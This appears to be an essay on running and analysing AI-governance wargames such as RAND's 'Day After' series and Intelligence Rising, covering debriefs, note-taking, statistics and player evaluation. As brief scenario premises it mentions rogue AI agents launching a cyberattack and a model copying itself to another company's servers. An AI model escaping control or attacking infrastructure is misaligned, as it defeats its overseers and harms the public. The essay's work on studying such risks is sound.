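The AI's player then shows the card with the AI's values and explains the plan. The facilitator reveals the secret moves, the private facts on the role sheets and any bonuses the AI received. The operator shows what the AI-run seats considered doing. Players may discover that the president and the civil society coalition both wanted outside tests of the merged lab's models but never discussed them. A missed deal like that deserves more time than the details of the final catastrophe.

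Some runs of RAND's "Day After" games include *backcasting*, in which players ask what somebody could have done before the crisis to prevent it or soften its effects. In "Robot Insurgency", the scenario about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, players wanted a way to shut down dangerous machines. When two groups used backcasting to consider how shutdown switches would get into so many products, they saw that the idea raised concerns about security and civil rights, and some players doubted that the government could work with all the companies involved.

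In a contest, the facilitator can ask what was the earliest decision that would have changed the ending, and which seat had the power to make it. It helps to have the dice rolls at hand, because they show which results came down to luck. If the coalition's lawsuit failed by one point, that is a poor reason to conclude that lawsuits don't work.

The facilitator then asks which rule or ruling produced each lesson that players propose. In the example exercise, unpopular presidents lose three months because the designer set the approval threshold at 40%. The lesson that two labs can race because neither trusts the other also depends on a rule, that moves are simultaneous, but real labs can't see each other's plans either, so this lesson is more likely to hold outside the exercise. RAND's paper on Tsunami, its game about relations between states, also separates lessons about how nations might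 behave from lessons about designing the game.

Finally, each player writes down one thing they could do in their own job within three months. "Find out who in my department can order an outside test of a model" is a better commitment than "take AI risk more seriously", because someone can check whether it happened. It also takes little effort and is easy to reverse, which matters because players are committing to it right after an alarming exercise.

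The group doesn't have to agree on anything. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* argues that a good design identifies where players disagree and preserves those disagreements for later research. If half the players think the merger made the labs safer and half think it provoked Beijing, the note-taker should record both views and ask each side what evidence would change its mind.

### Issues, capabilities and playbooks

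RAND's note-takers listen for *issues*, which are judgements the players' advice depends on; *capabilities*, which the players wish the government had; and *playbooks*, which are plans they wish someone had already written. Analysts watch several runs of a scenario, then compare the notes and look for items that recur.

An example from "Robot Insurgency" shows how issues, capabilities and playbooks connect. Players wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which systems those were, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. The issue was what to unplug first. The capability was a way to shut down selected systems in cooperation with the companies that run them, and the playbook was a plan for doing so without catastrophic effects on residents. Smith and colleagues identified seven issues, seven capabilities and five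 playbooks from four runs.

The notes are useful to a ministry because each item suggests work to do. Note-takers record the capabilities and playbooks that players request, as well as those that a discussion only implies. A designer who copies the method should therefore mark which items players stated and which the note-taker inferred.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising used a form instead. It covers the date, place and group, any changes to the game, and what happened in the early, middle, late and final stages. The facilitator also ranks eleven themes by prominence, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. But the form was optional, and the facilitators completed it for only 17 of the 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games.

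*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this material was turned into findings. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions, then they grouped the answers together. Listing the answers separately was a good precaution, but the evidence for the 26 games without a form is mostly memory, in some cases after nearly four years. Dramatic games are easier to remember than dull ones, so the findings may overstate how often things went badly wrong.

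The example exercise avoids this problem by having a note-taker who does nothing else. The staff also stay for half an hour after the players leave and complete the form together.

### Names and AI analysis

Officials who admit in a debrief that they had no idea whom to call will want to know where that admission will appear. Smith and colleagues give the number of players in each of four broad categories, such as senior analysts or current and former government staff, and describe what "participants" said without naming anyone.

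Leaving out names isn't enough to keep players anonymous in a small exercise. Everyone who attended the example exercise knows who played the press, so quoting "the press player" in a report identifies that person to them. The staff can keep a working record by seat, delete it on a date agreed with the players, and share a version that says only "a player". The shared version can still say how officials and executives differed, as long as each group has at least four people.

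Language models can help analyse the notes, but the organisers need to decide how much to trust the results. For its report on economic and societal impacts, RAND used a secure internal AI tool to combine the notes from 26 games, then had people review the result for accuracy and completeness. In Global 21, a US Naval War College game with more than 700 participants, analysts gave the game's data to an AI system called MAGE, kept its findings separate from their own, and compared the two afterwards.

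Separate analysis takes more work but is probably safer. A reviewer can check what the tool wrote against the notes, but will find it much harder to spot an important remark that the tool left out. Compton and colleagues concluded that such tools were improving but weren't yet good enough for data as complex as a wargame's. The tools could struggle to identify which individual decisions mattered, combine information from different sources, and separate important developments from noise.

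The example exercise has only 90 moves, so people can read everything. If they also want an AI analysis, they should write their own findings first. They should run the model on their own computer, because the players agreed that only written moves and messages, not notes of what they said, could be sent to an outside company.

In Global 21, a few players made tactical decisions on behalf of commanders while the staff were working out results, and analysts had to keep those decisions apart from the commanders' own. In an exercise with AI-run seats, the record should show whether each decision came from a person, a model, a prepared standing move or the facilitator, so that readers don't mistake a model's choice for an official's.

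### What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Theft was one of the most common events. Governments and companies stole AI models or research secrets, often late in the game, and players who had neglected security lost their lead. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, which made theft attractive and likely to work.

Companies almost always raced when their research was public. In most games, governments joined in by funding or backing their own companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. The side that was behind sometimes attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Military conflict never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres, set back safety research and gave everyone a reason to hurry.

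Governments mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused. Some were still working on disinformation and data protection while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. The game's shared stability score typically started at 7 out of 10 and could fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. American teams spent much of their time on elections, and a change of president could undo agreements that other countries had relied on.

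The few agreements to slow AI development or pursue it jointly usually had at least one defector. Still, the better endings nearly always involved coordination between states, and pausing before developing the most advanced AI often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators found that trust had to build over years of game time, because deals drafted in the last few minutes rarely satisfied both sides.

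In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered teams with the most advanced AI the chance to delay its release because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Many of these players knew about AI safety and had spent earlier turns telling others how important it was.

### What RAND's players kept asking for

RAND's findings are mostly about what governments lack. Across several scenarios, players wanted officials to be able to examine advanced AI themselves. In "Robot Insurgency", players needed to know what the rogue agents were and where they came from, but noted that private companies had most of the expertise. The report on economic and societal impacts recommends that governments build their own capacity to test AI instead of relying on what labs report.

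Players also wanted measures they could use without a long debate. For a wave of job losses, the same report proposes tracking the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to begin when losses pass a threshold. It also recommends testing shorter working weeks and a universal basic income before a crisis. In the "Societal Warfare" games, about a Chinese campaign to exploit American anger over AI, players struggled to identify the culprit in time to respond. RAND's researchers recommend faster attribution and clearer roles for federal and state agencies.

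China presented players with a dilemma in very different scenarios. In the economic games, adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could mean the United States lost its position abroad, and players found no easy answer. In "Cyber Surprise", a Chinese AI was closing off American access to Chinese networks, and *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that some players suggested trying to acquire the Chinese model.

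RAND's economic report and its report on loss of control each cover 26 games, and both include games of the "Business and Civil Society" scenario from overlapping months. The reports may count some of the same games, so together they may cover fewer than 52. Eight reports in the series cover at most 102 games, while RAND says it has run hundreds. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished games went differently.

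### Findings that the rules helped to produce

Some of Intelligence Rising's results follow closely from how the game works:

| Finding | Rule or practice behind it |
|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | The designers made companies create new problems unless governments act early |
| Washington rarely nationalises a lab outright | Facilitators can require extra rolls for resistance in Congress or the courts |
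| Parties break treaties | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or defect |
| Elections disrupt American policy | A die roll decides an election every two turns |
| AI advances very fast | The designers chose a faster pace than they expected in reality |

A rule can still be realistic. American courts would probably resist a forced takeover, and the designers note that AI progress since 2020 has been closer to their exaggerated pace than they had expected. But the evidence for those claims comes from courts and AI research, not from the 43 games.

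Behaviour that the rules did not require is more informative. Facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, yet their players spent most turns at the same table planning together. This behaviour may still show only what the players believed about China. Most were from Europe or the United States, and the facilitators observed that they were much less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. The same doubt applies to the finding that China acted more consistently than the United States and took safety at least as seriously.

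RAND's note-taking creates a similar problem. Note-takers who have to look for missing capabilities and playbooks will find some in any crisis, so the template largely produces the finding that "players wanted a playbook". The demand for better attribution also comes partly from scenarios that hide the attacker. The more useful result from "Robot Insurgency" is that the responses to different attackers were incompatible. A designer could have guessed this, but nobody wrote it into the rules.

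### Zero delays in 43 games

The finding that no team delayed release sounds like strong evidence, and a simple calculation shows how strong it would be under ideal conditions. If a team delays in a share *r* of games and the games are independent, the chance of seeing no delay in *n* games is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

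*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*r* is about 7% for 43 games but 53% for four, so a small series is weak evidence. For example, all four "Robot Insurgency" groups wanted a private channel to Beijing, but even if those runs were independent, up to about half of similar groups might not want one.

The 43 games weren't independent either. They had the same designers, the same three facilitators and largely the same rules, and the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons. If the facilitator's style completely determined whether a team would wait, the 43 games would amount to only three independent observations. A milder assumption is that two games with the same facilitator are slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.1. The facilitators ran 15 to 20 games each, some of them together, but splitting the 43 evenly gives about 14.3 per facilitator. The standard correction is to divide 43 by 1 + (14.3 − 1)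 × 0.1, or about 2.3, which leaves the equivalent of about 18 independent games.

| The 43 games are worth | Highest plausible rate of delay |
|---|---|
| 43 independent games | 7% |
| 18 independent games | 15% |
| 3 independent games | 63% |

Nobody has measured the real correlation, so none of these figures can be treated as the right one. The players were also similar to one another. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many members of that movement are concerned about AI risk.

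Such players were acting as companies, and may have released the AI because they think real companies would. The result would then measure what people in AI safety expect of labs. If they were following their own judgment instead, the result is arguably stronger, since people who worry about AI should be the most willing to wait. The end of the game also matters, because a team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win and never sees the benefit of its caution, whereas a real lab would continue to exist.

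Even a perfect estimate would therefore apply only to this game and to players like these. The result is best treated as a hypothesis that labs that support safety in general will still not stop at the final step. A designer can test this by adding turns after the release decision, removing the victory conditions, or giving a safety-minded rival a credible way to wait too. If teams still refuse to delay under other designers' rules, the hypothesis becomes much more interesting.

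### The designer's beliefs

A sceptic could argue that the findings of these exercises are just the designer's own beliefs. Intelligence Rising is open to this criticism because its three facilitators helped create it and wrote the paper about it, and one of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. When Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, it treated a game partly built on that alarm as independent confirmation.

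Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They note that existing facilitators recruited new ones through professional networks, and that the three who ran these games were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also call for other teams to develop and run their own exercises and compare results.

People often don't know what follows from their own assumptions, and pointing this out is a better reply than admitting bias. War on the Rocks' *Whispers from Wargames About the Gray Zone* calls game results equivocal but argues that games can reveal the incentives built into a situation. The facilitators changed their minds in ways the rules didn't dictate. They became more worried about war between the racing states, and more willing to accept China "winning" as long as Western countries kept their autonomy. They concluded that a state that is behind may attack unless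 it has a guarantee of surviving the other side's victory.

A game is something like a derivation. If its assumptions hold, its conclusions deserve attention, and someone who rejects an assumption can ask to see the game run without it. This works only if the organisers publish the rules, the odds and the main rulings along with the findings. It doesn't help much when a facilitator made the decisive ruling on the spot and nobody wrote down why.

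### Persuasion without evidence

The second worry is that a vivid exercise can change what people believe and feel about AI. The designers of Intelligence Rising chose a fast pace of AI progress partly so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they thought. The facilitators say their own uncertainty became more visceral, even though they knew how the game worked.

Suppose a player believes there is a 20% chance that a real AI race would end in disaster, and the game ends in disaster 90% of the time whether or not real races are dangerous. A disastrous ending is then no evidence about real races, so the player's estimate should still be 20% afterwards. If it has risen to 40%, the debrief should help the player work out whether a good argument made during play changed their mind or the experience itself did.

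Charles Edward Gehrke defends wargames in a *Naval War College Review* article that the naval blogger CDR Salamander (2026) quotes at length in *The Use and Abuse of War Games*. Gehrke argues that wargames were never suited to prediction and mainly help players recognise threats. Players experience why a situation looks dangerous and how others might react to it. By this standard, a game succeeds if it exposes a threat they had overlooked or an assumption they hadn't examined. The Hoover Institution similarly considers the US Navy's games between the world wars a success, though not as tools for prediction.

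This is a good answer to the complaint that a game got the future wrong, but it is less reassuring about AI, where nobody has seen most of the threats. Training can also teach people to recognise a danger that doesn't exist. An official who has seen an AI escape in five games may mistake an ordinary software fault for an escape. One remedy is to vary the AI's goals, as the example exercise does with its cards. Another is to tell players at the start of the debrief how often the game ends badly and why.

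### Players who aren't presidents

The people who would make these decisions seldom take part in the exercises. Intelligence Rising's players were mostly young, educated and fairly well off, and Americans playing a president had trouble switching to the other party after an in-game election. RAND reaches more senior people, but its "Societal Warfare" players included law students, academics and RAND's own researchers as well as former officials. Players in both games also did not risk losing a real election, company or war.

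RAND replies that it isn't trying to predict what a president would do. Girven describes the games as a growing empirical base for understanding "the human side of AGI policy", including how people reason when technology moves faster than they can understand it. A law student who asks who has the authority to close a data centre is as useful for finding gaps in a plan as a minister who asks the same thing. No government has experience of a crisis over AGI, so real decision-makers have less of an advantage than they would in, say, a banking crisis.

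The defence covers claims that anyone can check after the game, such as "the government has no list of what to unplug", but not findings such as "American leaders would escalate", which tend to attract the most attention. A designer can sort results by asking whether someone could confirm them without running another exercise.

### Whether anyone learns or acts differently

Many sponsors care less about the accuracy of the findings than about the effect on the players. A writer in War on the Rocks says that a wargame has value if players or sponsors are better equipped afterwards, and that nothing else matters. That is a reasonable standard for a training exercise, but somebody has to check whether it was met.

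There is very little evidence of this kind about exercises on advanced AI. Avin and colleagues called their early findings about role-play preliminary but promising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later reported that players' beliefs can change greatly, and that players became more humble about strategy and better understood the pressures on other actors. They say these are the facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after the games.

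The 2024 version of the paper refers to a more rigorous evaluation, with surveys and interviews, as forthcoming work by Lara Mani and colleagues. As of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have been published. Mani also contributed to the online version of the game, so a study by outsiders would be useful too. No published research seems to have followed the players of any AI governance exercise to see whether they later acted differently.

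Military education has more experience with games but doesn't fill the gap in evidence. *IPME 2024 Wargaming Preferences* studied students who played *War at Sea* at the Naval War College and found that they appreciated its value for learning. Students can enjoy a game and believe it taught them something without performing any better. RAi UK, a British programme on responsible AI, has adapted a megagame to collect research data and used the same scenarios in workshops in Britain and Australia, which at least makes it possible to compare groups.

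*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses a simple survey design that organisers can borrow, although the event, at Harvard, wasn't a game. Beforehand, people answered four questions on their phones, including the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Afterwards they answered the same questions and said how much they had already known about the arguments, so researchers can compare newcomers with people who already knew them well.

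An exercise also needs at least one question that tests skill, because players can become more worried without becoming better prepared. Before and after the example exercise, each player could spend five minutes reading about a crisis, such as a lab reporting that its model has copied itself to another company's servers, and listing the first three things they would try to find out. The two crises should be different but equally hard, and half the players should get them in the opposite order. Someone who doesn't know which answers were written before the exercise then marks them.

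A run with 12 players can detect only large effects. If individual changes in a probability estimate have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average change is 20/√12, or about 6 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points either way. An average rise of 10 points could be due to chance. Combining five runs of the same exercise, with 60 players in total, narrows the interval to about 5 points either way.

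People may also change their answers because of the news, or because they can guess what the organisers hope to hear. Anonymous forms help with the second problem. If there are more volunteers than places, organisers can account for the news by drawing lots for who plays first and having the others answer both sets of questions while they wait for a later session.

The most useful measurement comes three months later, when the organisers ask what players did about each commitment. If nine of twelve players promised to find out who can order an outside test and only two did, the exercise changed their intentions more than their work. If several tried and learned that nobody has that authority, their ministry can confirm and fix that gap, regardless of what happened in the game.
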